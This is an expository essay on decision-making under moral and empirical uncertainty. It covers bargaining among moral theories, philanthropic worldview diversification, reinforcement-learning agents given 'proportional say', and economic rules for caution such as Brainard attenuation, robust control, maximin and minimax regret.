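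Plant uses two choices to illustrate the difference between factual and moral doubt. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, the person can save one life or convert someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and on which a conversion is worth a billion lives. The second option has an expected value of 1,000 lives in both cases. Plant thinks it is reasonable to take the gamble in the first case but a mistake in the second, where the supposed benefit probably has no value. However, whether a conversion saves a soul depends largely on what happens after death, which is a question of fact. The contrast may therefore show only that people distrust religious claims of this kind, not that moral doubt needs its own rule.

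### What the philanthropists do

Kaczmarek and colleagues also appeal to practice. Their main example is Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and follows a policy it calls worldview diversification. In November 2025 the organisation announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving 2025). It says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has distributed more than $4 billion.

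Coefficient Giving's current policy, set out in *Worldview Diversification*, divides money among four worldviews, each combining moral beliefs with beliefs about facts and strategy. One prioritises measurable gains in health and wellbeing, another preventing global catastrophes, a third scientific and technological progress, and the fourth a moral outlook that includes animals. The organisation generally sets the shares according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, but it claims no precise formula. Open Philanthropy's original statement of the policy also left open how far to divide resources. The policy is looser than proportional sharing, and Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the two only appear to match.

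Some of the organisation's reasons are unrelated to fair shares. It expects the best opportunities under each worldview to run out, so a very large donor does more good by funding several worldviews. It also wants to be able to change direction quickly and to apply lessons from one field to another. It thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on a single cause. That advice follows from diminishing returns but fits badly with proportional sharing, under which Jane should divide her budget whether it is $100 or $100 million.

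In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It also expanded its work on AI and biosecurity because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. That expansion reflects a judgment about timing, which can change how much money a worldview receives without changing how credible it is. Dividing money this way shows that serious donors are unwilling to commit everything to one moral outlook. It gives much less support to the claim that a worldview with 40% credence should receive 40% of the money.

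### Bargaining from a fair share

A literal split can be pointless when two theories favour opposite results. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births or a contraception programme that prevents two pregnancies. She can also buy bed nets that protect children from malaria, which is good but second best on both theories. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Her gift then scores

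10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism, and

−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism.

Splitting the money equally between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, no better than spending nothing. Spending it all on nets scores 3 on both. Yet the utilitarian representative, acting alone, would never choose nets, because moving money from nets to fertility raises the utilitarian score whatever the other representative does. The anti-natalist representative has the same reason to move money from nets to contraception. They can reach the better result only through a contract that binds them both.

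To decide which contract they would sign, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The disagreement point, *d*, is what happens if the parties fail to agree. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are an action's scores on the two theories, the Nash bargaining solution is the action *a* that maximises

(*V*₁(*a*) − *V*₁(*d*)) × (*V*₂(*a*) − *V*₂(*d*)),

among actions that leave neither party worse off than at *d*. Multiplying the gains favours an even distribution of them. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of only 12, although both pairs add up to 8.

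Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. Changing the units of one party's scores must not change the result. No available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the other. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. Because of the first condition, the agent doesn't need a common scale for the theories, and no theory gains influence just because its numbers are enormous.

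In Jane's case, the disagreement point is the half-and-half split, with scores of 0. The product is therefore 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

Suppose Jane's credence in total utilitarianism rises to 60%. Without a deal, 60% of the money would go to fertility and 40% to contraception, which scores 2 for the utilitarian representative and −2 for the anti-natalist one. The utilitarian representative therefore has less to gain from a deal than when the credences were equal. The formula now gives about 12% of the budget to fertility and 88% to nets. Contraception gets nothing, although Jane still has 40% credence in anti-natalism. Nets get the whole budget as long as neither credence is above 54.5%. Above that point, the share for the programme favoured by the more likely theory rises linearly, and it equals her credence in that theory only when she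 is certain.

These figures also show a weakness in the plain product. Suppose Jane notices that total utilitarianism has two versions, which agree about this case, and gives each 30%. Three representatives now bargain, and the utilitarian gain counts twice in the product. Fertility's share rises from 12% to about 21%, although nothing relevant has changed. My Favourite Theory had a similar problem with Sophie's two kinds of utilitarianism. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) avoids the problem by raising each gain to the power of the agent's credence in the theory before multiplying. Fertility then gets about 17%, however finely Jane divides utilitarianism. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the choice between the two formulas unimportant for their purposes, but here it changes Fertility's share.

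The disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, matters even more. In a real negotiation there is usually a fact about what that outcome would be, but theories do not really negotiate, so the agent has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in it, the worst available score on each theory, and the result of doing nothing. They would pick whichever makes the rule's verdicts most satisfactory. The property model offers a more principled choice, since owners who fail to agree spend what they own.

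Lloyd shows the effect of this with a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory is cautious, so that a guaranteed 36% of the budget is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. If the alternative to a deal is a lottery, the health representative will accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and the bargain gives health only about half the budget. If the alternative is ownership, the representative is already sure of 60% and keeps it. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it is cautious.

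To choose between deals, Lloyd has the representatives begin by accepting only their favourites and then lower their demands at the same pace until there is at least one deal they all accept. He doesn't use Nash's method because it requires every theory to evaluate gambles by their expected value, and some theories are more cautious. He presents his method as promising, but not as the only possible one.

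### Choices that an agent cannot divide

Many moral choices involve no resources to divide. In these cases, Lloyd gives the representatives lottery tickets, with chances of winning equal to the agent's credences, and the winner decides what the agent does. The representatives can still make contracts before the draw.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooded mine, where 10 giraffes are trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Partly blocking both kills every animal. If the agent blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. The agent is equally torn between Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and that of the philosopher Shelly Kagan, on which it counts for a quarter as much. They give these scores:

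| Choice | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, a fair lottery would choose between shafts A and B. Its average score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft scores 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both representatives prefer to agree on that before the draw, and the lottery is never held.

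The published scores for blocking neither shaft do not match the story, since 6 giraffes and 12 canaries should count for 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's. The correction does not change the bargain, but it does change what a maximiser would choose. If a giraffe has the same value on both views, blocking neither has an expected value of 12 on the published scores, so a maximiser would block shaft B, which has 12.5. On the corrected scores, blocking neither has 13.5, so a maximiser would choose that instead. Bargaining and maximising therefore disagree only on the published scores, where the bargainer accepts half a point less expected value for a result that is decent on both views.

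A contract is impossible when the theories are directly opposed. In another of their cases, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes George, a man wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. The agent has 10% credence in a theory on which pushing him is best and 90% in one that forbids it. One representative wants the push to be as likely as possible and the other wants the opposite, so they have nothing to trade. The lottery goes ahead, with a 10% chance that George dies. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

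They therefore offer an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if there would be a lottery, but none is held. The agent takes the action they agree on or, if they don't agree, the action that would have been most likely to win, so George is safe. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed a similar idea in 2021 for the moral parliament, an older model in which delegates for each theory debate and vote on what the agent should do. Their delegates bargain under a voting rule that makes an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

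Without the real lottery, an agent acts entirely on a theory with 51% credence and disregards one with 49% when no deal is possible, however much is at stake according to the second. This amounts to choosing the option most likely to be right, and it has the same faults as that policy. If the three swaps that left Ursula worse off came one at a time and without warning, an agent using the imaginary lottery would accept all of them.

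Bargaining over several choices at once can restore some sensitivity to stakes. Plant imagines a diner who slightly prefers meat to salad, with 40% credence in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in one on which both meals are permissible. Dividing the plate 40:60 would be absurd, and a lottery would ignore how little the representative of the permissive theory cares about the choice. Plant suggests that the two theories' representatives would agree on the salad, perhaps in return for more charity work later. That trade is possible only if the agent considers dinner and the charity work together.

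### When two choices become one

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt base an objection on this dependence. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on supporting homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much more important than supporting homeless people. Under common-sense morality, killing is much worse than letting die, and supporting homeless people is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The table lists the utilitarian score first.

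| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers each decision separately, the theories are directly opposed both times, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. On average, the two tosses score 0 on both theories. If she considers the decisions together, she can let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. Her credences and options are the same either way, but the advice is different.

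Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. The only description that isn't arbitrary would cover every choice Jenny will ever face, and nobody could use such a description. Maximising expected value avoids the difficulty here. If the scores are on a common scale, letting the two die is better by 9 points on average whatever she does with the money, and reducing extinction risk is better by 9 points whatever she does about the killing. She therefore reaches the same result whether she takes the decisions separately or together.

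Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are naturally understood as the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as options in a single choice and take the compromise. No human can settle a plan for the rest of their life, so the rule does not require one. They also point out that maximisers who rescale each theory's scores face a version of the same problem, because they must decide which set of options to rescale over.

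The reply deals with Jenny's case, but where it draws the line depends on how well the agent can plan. Two people with the same credences and the same future choices could get different advice because one can hold a longer plan in mind. The reply also doesn't help with unexpected choices. Lloyd's theory handles these better, since representatives can sign contracts about choices that may or may not arise, but working out those contracts for a real life would be extremely complicated. Lloyd answers that the true theory may well be complicated and that people could approximate it with a simpler procedure, which he leaves to future research.

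In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of maximising. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a milder verdict from the version published in 2024, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to maximising.

### Splitting the pot or tossing a coin for it

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a further objection about the case that first made proportional sharing attractive. When scores rise in a straight line with spending and the disagreement point is the worst result on each theory, the Nash rule does recommend dividing a budget in proportion to credence. But a donor satisfies the rule equally well by tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole budget to one cause.

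With Jane's original figures, dividing her budget 60:40 scores 340 on the first theory and 260 on the second. A lottery that gives everything to deworming with probability 0.6 has the same average scores, 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340 on the first theory and 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500 = 260 on the second. The Nash formula uses only these averages, so it rates the two policies equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

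The problem arises because the Nash rule is risk-averse about which theory is true but not about how events turn out. Suppose the disagreement point is 0 and an agent has equal credence in two theories. One option is certain to score 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second, giving a product of 2. Under another option, a fair coin decides which theory gets the 2 and which gets the 1, so the average score is 1.5 on each theory and the product is 2.25. The Nash rule ranks the coin option higher because maximising the credence-weighted product amounts to maximising an average of logarithms across theories, and the rule averages over chance outcomes within each theory before taking those logarithms.

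Lloyd is not sure that indifference between a split and a coin toss is so implausible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt themselves consider the defence that if thousands of donors tossed weighted coins, their combined donations would be close to a proportional split anyway. They reject it because it addresses coordination between donors, when the question was what one uncertain person should do.

The property model also offers a partial answer. Jane's representatives start with 60 and 40 units and make a deal only if both gain. A fair gamble for the whole budget benefits neither, so they keep the split. This is the intuitive result, but it follows only because the model starts from the split. Neither theory ranks the gamble below the split, so the donor's reluctance to toss the coin remains unexplained.

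### Learning agents with "proportional say"

Computer scientists have tried to build proportional influence into machines. Kyle Bogosian discussed moral uncertainty in AI in 2017, but without algorithms or experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman provided both in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020, published in conference proceedings in 2021). Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for some results and penalising it for others. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the program a separate reward for each moral theory and required "proportional say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend on the designer's credence in it, not on the size of its rewards.

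The program moved around a small grid while a trolley headed for 1 to 10 people. It could flip a switch to send the trolley towards a single bystander instead. The utilitarian reward counted everyone harmed, while the deontological reward (based on rules about how one may act) counted only harm the program caused. In a second version, flipping the switch sent the trolley towards two bystanders, and the program could also push a large man onto the track. Pushing him was the best action under the utilitarian theory and the worst under the deontological one, so flipping the switch became a compromise.

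In the first method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represented each theory. Both programs had the same budget of votes for each run, the designers weighted the votes by credence, and the action with the highest total won. When a run contained only one decision, each program spent its whole budget on its favourite action. The theory with more credence therefore always won, whether the switch would save one person or nine. Apart from minor artefacts, the compromise action never won. When a run contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second was unknown, the programs learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first. Adding a second problem thus changed the verdict on the first, much as Jenny's choice about killing changed when she considered it together with her donation.

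The second method was the variance voting of the previous section, which rescales each theory's scores to give them the same average spread. It responded to the number of people at risk and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. But it had a different fault, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people and was the worst option on both theories. The program never took this action, yet in many settings its presence changed the choice from flipping the switch to doing nothing. The doomsday action widened the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian preference for flipping the switch counted for less after rescaling. Removing the doomsday action solves the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that remedy to harder cases.

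Ecoffet and Lehman also argued against giving each theory a chance of deciding in proportion to its credence. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever and every other theory condemns it. If a program draws lots at every step, it has about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps. Lloyd's representatives might prevent this by trading for that theory's ticket before each draw, but only if they have something its representative wants. Drawing once, before deployment, would keep the risk at 0.1%. Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy their own programs and each change in credences would require a new draw.

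These experiments used invented rewards, two theories at a time and a single training run for each variant. They show how particular voting rules behave but do not test which behaviour is morally better. Mainly, they show that "proportional say" can mean several things that lead to different actions.

Later work has moved away from fixed proportional shares. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a planning system ranks moral theories, and a higher-ranked theory overrides a lower one whatever the stakes. In its main example, the best plan is to steal insulin under a utilitarian theory and to wait under an absolutist one. The ranking settles the conflict unless the two theories are ranked equally, in which case the system needs another method. Such a ranking is simple to apply, but the second theory has influence only when the first rates the options equally. *Accounting for Context*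 studies a system that learns people's ethical preferences from simulated scenarios and combines them, and examines how the result changes when credences vary with the situation. Ecoffet and Lehman had assumed that a designer or a survey would fix the credences in advance.

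## The case for smaller steps and protection against the worst case

Every rule for dividing resources among moral theories requires credences, which must come from a designer, a survey or the agent itself. People who set interest rates or approve medical treatments often have only rough credences, or none they trust. Economists and engineers have developed two policies for such cases. An agent unsure how strong an effect its action will have can take a smaller step than its best estimate suggests. An agent that cannot assign probabilities at all can choose the action whose worst result is least bad, or the one with the smallest maximum regret. Under both policies, the right amount of caution depends on how bad the possible mistakes are, and it seldom equals the chance of making one.

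### Why an uncertain effect calls for a smaller dose

The standard argument for smaller steps comes from Brainard (1967), *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. A policymaker wants to move some outcome, such as inflation, by an amount *y*. An action of size *u* moves it by *bu*, where *b* is the effect per unit of action. She is uncertain about *b*, and her credences about it have mean *m* and variance *s*². Her loss is the square of the distance by which she misses, (*y* − *bu*)², so a miss of 2 units is four times as bad as a miss of 1.

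Averaging the loss over the possible values of *b* gives

(*y* − *mu*)² + *s*²*u*².

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the spread of the results, which grows with the size of the action because the unknown strength multiplies it. The expected loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to *u* is zero:

−2*m*(*y* − *mu*) + 2*s*²*u* = 0, so *u* = *my*/(*m*² + *s*²).

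A policymaker who was certain that the strength was *m* would choose *y*/*m*. When *m* = 1, this is *y*, but the best action falls to 0.8*y* if *s* = 0.5 and to 0.5*y* if *s* = 1. With *s* = 0.5, choosing *y* has an expected loss of 0.25*y*², compared with 0.20*y*² for choosing 0.8*y*. She accepts an outcome that is 0.2*y* short of the target on average in return for less spread.

This caution comes entirely from maximising expected value, with a loss that rises more and more steeply as the miss grows. It doesn't involve randomly mixing actions. Suppose that, with *s* = 0.5, she took the full step with probability 0.8 and otherwise did nothing. Her average action would still be 0.8*y*, but her expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.25*y*² + 0.2 × *y*² = 0.40*y*², twice that of the smaller step.

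The size of the step does not follow her credence that she is right, either. Suppose she has 0.6 credence that *b* = 1 and 0.4 credence that she is wrong about this. The formula gives very different advice depending on what being wrong would mean:

| What the action does if she is wrong | Best action |
|---|---|
| Nothing (*b* = 0) | *y* |
| Twice as much (*b* = 2) | 0.64*y* |
| The opposite (*b* = −1) | 0.2*y* |

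If an action might do nothing, an agent should choose the size that is right if it works, because the size makes no difference if it doesn't. If the action might have the opposite of its intended effect, she should barely act, because a large action could do great harm.

A policymaker's uncertainty about outside shocks that will hit the outcome after she acts gives her no reason for caution. These shocks add the same amount to the spread of outcomes whatever she does, so they don't change the best action. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, uses this to argue that Brainard's result is not a general principle of caution. Later economists found cases in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response than certainty would, and Brainard's paper already contained some.

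### When other people anticipate the caution

Central bankers took up Brainard's idea after the economist Alan Blinder popularised it in the 1990s. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, gave a version of it in 2019: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." But *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows that caution can be self-defeating, because the people whose prices and wages a central bank hopes to influence form expectations about the bank.

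Suppose a shock will lower inflation by 1 percentage point. The bank can raise inflation by cutting interest rates, but because it is unsure how well this works, it offsets only 80% of any shortfall. If everyone still expected inflation to be on target, it would end up 0.2 points too low, which the bank is willing to accept. But firms that see the shock coming and know how the bank responds will expect low inflation and set lower prices. The bank then faces a shortfall of 1.2 points and leaves 0.24 of it, so firms expect even lower inflation. The process settles at a shortfall of 1.25 points. The bank offsets 80% of that, or 1 point, so it cuts interest rates as much as a fully confident bank would have, but inflation still ends up 0.25 points below target.

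If the bank offsets only half of any shortfall, the same process leaves inflation one point too low, and the bank again ends up making the full cut in interest rates. Caution remains better only against shocks that firms did not foresee. For shocks they did foresee, Dupraz and colleagues find that the bank would do better to commit in advance to a full response. If it cannot, society should appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. In another of their models, firms learn of a shock gradually, and the bank can act cautiously at first but must eventually make the whole cut.

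The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that expected inflation feeds fully into actual inflation. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that a model this simple cannot estimate how much harm caution does in practice. The problem can also arise outside banking. Brainard's formula takes the distance to the target as given, so it can mislead any agent if that distance grows because others know the agent is cautious.

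### An imagined opponent

Brainard's policymaker has a mean and a variance for the quantity she is unsure about. Many agents have only one working model of the world and suspect that it is wrong in ways they cannot list. Control engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when policies they had designed assuming a model was correct sometimes performed much worse than the model predicted. Their solution was robust control, which means designing a policy that works tolerably well for every model close to the working one. Hansen and Sargent (2001) adapted the method for economics in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*.

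One way to protect against the worst case is to imagine a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent chooses a policy, and the opponent distorts the agent's model to make that policy perform as badly as possible. The opponent incurs a penalty for each distortion, which grows with the statistical distance between the distorted model and the original. The agent looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. The opponent is only a device for finding a policy's weak points, so using it doesn't require believing that nature is hostile.

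A small example shows what the price does. An agent wants to cancel a shock of size *y* with an action *u*, but acting is itself costly, so its loss is (*y* − *u*)² + *u*². If the agent trusts its model, it does best to choose 0.5*y*. Now let the opponent add a distortion *d* to the shock at a price of *θd*², where *θ* is the penalty parameter. The agent wants to make the following quantity small and the opponent wants to make it large:

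(*y* + *d* − *u*)² + *u*² − *θd*².

When *θ* is greater than 1, the opponent's best choice is *d* = (*y* − *u*)/(*θ* − 1), so it does more damage when the agent leaves more of the shock in place. The agent's best reply is *u* = *θy*/(2*θ* − 1). If the penalty is infinite, the opponent chooses no distortion and the agent chooses 0.5*y*, as before. The agent chooses about 0.67*y* when *θ* = 2 and 0.75*y* when *θ* = 1.5. If *θ* is below 1, the opponent can do unlimited damage whatever the agent does.

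The penalty parameter therefore reflects how much the agent distrusts its model, but it is not a probability. Hansen and Sargent set it according to how easily a statistician could tell the distorted model from the original. They used economist Laurence Ball's model of inflation and output and assumed 147 observations. With an infinite penalty, the two models are identical, so a statistician trying to tell them apart is wrong half the time. With a moderate penalty, the statistician is still wrong 25% of the time, and Hansen and Sargent think it reasonable for a central bank to protect itself against distortions that are so hard to detect. Their robust rules did worse than the ordinary rule when Ball's model was correct and better when it was sufficiently distorted.

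### Whether the worst case calls for more action or less

In Ball's model, the robust central bank moves interest rates more aggressively than a bank that trusts the model. The ordinary policy is most vulnerable to persistent errors, so the opponent replaces the model's brief, unrelated shocks with long-lasting ones. The robust bank therefore responds more strongly to each shock.

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found the same tendency in a two-equation model of the US economy. They studied simple rules for setting the interest rate based on inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. In most cases, the robust rule responded more strongly than the best rule for a bank with no doubts about the model. The results depended heavily on how they described those doubts. They preferred the worst-case approach partly because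 a realistic model has too many parameters for policymakers to assign probabilities to the possible values of each one, and partly because a policymaker may fear a breakdown whose source she cannot yet identify.

Some economists concluded that guarding against the worst case means acting more boldly, the reverse of Brainard's advice. Barlevy shows that this doesn't follow, by applying the worst-case rule to Brainard's own problem. Suppose the policymaker knows only that the strength of her action lies between *b*₁ and *b*₂, both positive. The largest possible loss is smallest when she would undershoot at the low end by as much as she would overshoot at the high end:

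*y* − *b*₁*u* = *b*₂*u* − *y*, so *u* = 2*y*/(*b*₁ + *b*₂).

She should therefore act as if the strength were at the midpoint of the range. If her ordinary estimate is 1 and the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5, she reduces her action to 0.67*y*. If the range runs from 0.1 to 1.5, she increases it to 1.25*y*. If her estimate is already at the midpoint, the uncertainty doesn't change her action.

If the action might also work backwards, under the worst-case rule she does nothing. She therefore acts in full if the range is 0.01 to 1.99, but not at all if it is the nearly identical −0.01 to 1.99. With the first range, her largest possible loss is 0.98*y*² if she acts in full and *y*² if she does nothing. Her whole policy thus depends on a 2% difference in the worst-case loss, even though acting would do far better over most of the range. Barlevy grants that some people will find this unappealing.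 Under Brainard's formula, by contrast, the response shrinks smoothly as the uncertainty grows.

Barlevy also explains the aggressive rules without appealing to pessimism. Long-lasting shocks do more damage than brief ones, so a policymaker who is unsure how long shocks last gains more by preparing for the lasting kind. She should respond more strongly even if she minimises her expected loss and gives extreme cases small probabilities. In 2003 Onatski and Williams used data to estimate the uncertainty in a small model of the US economy. They concluded that earlier work had probably found such aggressive rules because it overemphasised uncertainty about the economy's slow movements. An agent that knows only that its model may be wrong therefore cannot tell whether to do more or less until it works out which errors would do the most damage.

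### What worst-case protection gives up

The maximin rule, which economists use to minimise the largest possible loss, chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. A puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956 shows the rule's advantages and drawbacks. A hiker walks one mile straight into a forest from a long straight road, takes a nap and wakes up with no idea which way the road lies. The trees are so dense that he can find the road only by reaching it. He could walk one mile in any direction and then follow a circle around the place where he woke, which would get him to the road after at most 1 + 2π miles, or about 7.28. In 1957, John Isbell worked out a path that guarantees he reaches it within about 6.40 miles.

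Isbell's path is the shortest for the hiker in the worst case. Barlevy notes in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that the hiker could take shortcuts that search many directions quickly but make the walk longer if the road lies in the last place he looks. A hiker who treats all directions as equally likely and wants the shortest walk on average would take these shortcuts. No set of credences about the road's direction makes Isbell's path the shortest on average.

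The economist Lars Svensson has raised the same complaint against robust control, arguing that very improbable models can determine the policy. Barlevy replies that an agent with no probabilities has no basis for calling any model improbable. The reply is correct, but it is less convincing in economics than in the forest example. The hiker knows that the road touches a circle of one-mile radius around him, so geometry fixes his list of possibilities. An economist has to choose which models are close enough to the working model to worry about, and that choice already involves judging what is plausible. Hansen and Sargent's statistical test makes the judgment less arbitrary, but the economist still has to pick the test's error rate.

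Christopher Sims objected that maximin can violate the sure-thing principle, which requires an agent that would prefer an action however an open question turned out to prefer it while the question is still open. Agents who violate the principle may accept sets of bets on which they are almost certain to lose. Sims wanted policymakers to state their best credences, however rough, and minimise expected loss. He still saw a use for the worst-case calculation, because it can alert policymakers to possibilities they had overlooked but believe in on reflection. Barlevy considers the choice between the two approaches a matter of taste when no objective probabilities exist.

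### The worst result or the largest regret

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought maximin too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret in 1951. The two rules can lead to opposite choices for the planner from the first section, who divides patients between treatments A and B. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) describes a simpler case in which only the new treatment, B, is uncertain. Suppose the existing treatment, A, has an average value of 0.5 per patient, while B's average value is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The planner gives B to a fraction *δ* of the patients and A to the rest.

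Under maximin, the planner considers only the case where B is worth 0.2 and ignores the chance that B is far better. The average value is then 0.5 − 0.3*δ*, which is highest when nobody gets B.

Under minimax regret, the planner considers both possible mistakes. If B is worth 0.9, everyone who gets A loses 0.4, so the regret is 0.4(1 − *δ*). If B is worth 0.2, everyone who gets B loses 0.3, so the regret is 0.3*δ*. Raising *δ* reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

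0.4(1 − *δ*) = 0.3*δ*, so *δ* = (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.57.

| Share given B | Value if B is worth 0.2 | Value if B is worth 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 57% | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Like the umbrella calculation, this one doesn't use credences, so a planner who is 90% sure that B is worse still gives B to 57% of the patients.

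The 57% is the share of patients that minimax regret assigns to B, not a credence that B is the better treatment. Suppose B must be worth either 0.9 or 0.2. Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent between the treatments when her credence in 0.9 is about 43%, since 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.2 ≈ 0.5. She would then accept any division of the patients, including one that gives 57% of them to B, even though she thinks B is probably the worse treatment.

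The bounds and the measure of value determine B's share. The share rises to 62.5% if B could be worth as much as 1.0, and falls to 44% if it could be worth as little as 0. The formula also changes if the planner's payoff is concave. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the formula for a planner who values the logarithm of the average result. With the original bounds, it reduces B's share to about 43%. The shape of the payoff makes no difference under maximin, which uses only the order of the outcomes. A planner who maximises expected value may also divide the patients if the payoff is concave enough, but her division depends on her credences.

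Minimax regret has its own fault when the planner cannot divide the patients between treatments. Suppose everyone must receive the same treatment, A is worth 0.5, and B is worth either 0.2 or 0.9. B has the smaller maximum regret, 0.3 against 0.4 for A. Now add a treatment C, which is worth 1.0 when B is worth 0.2 and nothing when B is worth 0.9. The planner could now regret missing out on C, so A's maximum regret rises to 0.5 and B's to 0.8, while C's is 0.9. A planner who follows the rule therefore switches from B to A because of a treatment she does not choose. Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday action affected their program's choice in much the same way.

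Manski defends the minimax-regret rule on the grounds that a policy with a small maximum regret is never far from the best available, whatever the truth is. This is a good reason to use the rule when the bounds are well established and the planner can only guess at the probabilities within them. But the rule ignores evidence about what lies between the bounds, so the argument is a poor one when the planner has such evidence.

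### Revising the split as evidence arrives

A planner who faces a new group of people each year can use one group's results to decide how to treat the next. Under Manski's policy of adaptive diversification, the planner uses minimax regret to divide each group between treatments, and tightens the bounds on the treatments' outcomes as results come in. He illustrates it with a school district considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four high-school grades without the programme, and the average could be anything from 0 to 4 with it, so the district first assigns (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5% of pupils to the programme.

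A year later, the district learns that 90% of the pupils in the programme have completed their first grade. The average for the programme must therefore be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9) = 40%. The bounds continue to close in as the first group moves through school:

| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share enrolled |
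|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The policy gives each group the best division, judged by regret, given what is known at the time, so no group has to make a sacrifice for later ones. Under maximin, the district would enrol nobody and never discover that the programme works.

Ordinary experiments are usually much smaller. Manski reports that US drug approval trials typically give a new drug to two or three thousand people, out of a patient population that may number in the millions. Researchers also tend to stop early and measure a substitute for the result that matters, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Manski's policy avoids both limitations, but it exposes many more people to a treatment that may be worse. In the school example, a third of the first group joins a programme in which,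 as far as the district knows, they might not complete a single grade.

### When the evidence is noisy

Manski's share is simple because he assumes the planner knows the bounds exactly. In practice she has to estimate them from data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, Review of Economic Studies, 2026) examines what the standard rules recommend when the data is noisy and even an unlimited amount of it would not show which policy is better.

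They show that, under a mild condition, a policymaker satisfies maximin by keeping the existing policy whatever the data show. If both the old and the new policy could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically gives no guidance, because every way of responding to the data has the same worst case. They also find that no way of responding to the data dominates another, so a policymaker can't rule out even an eccentric response without adopting a more specific criterion.

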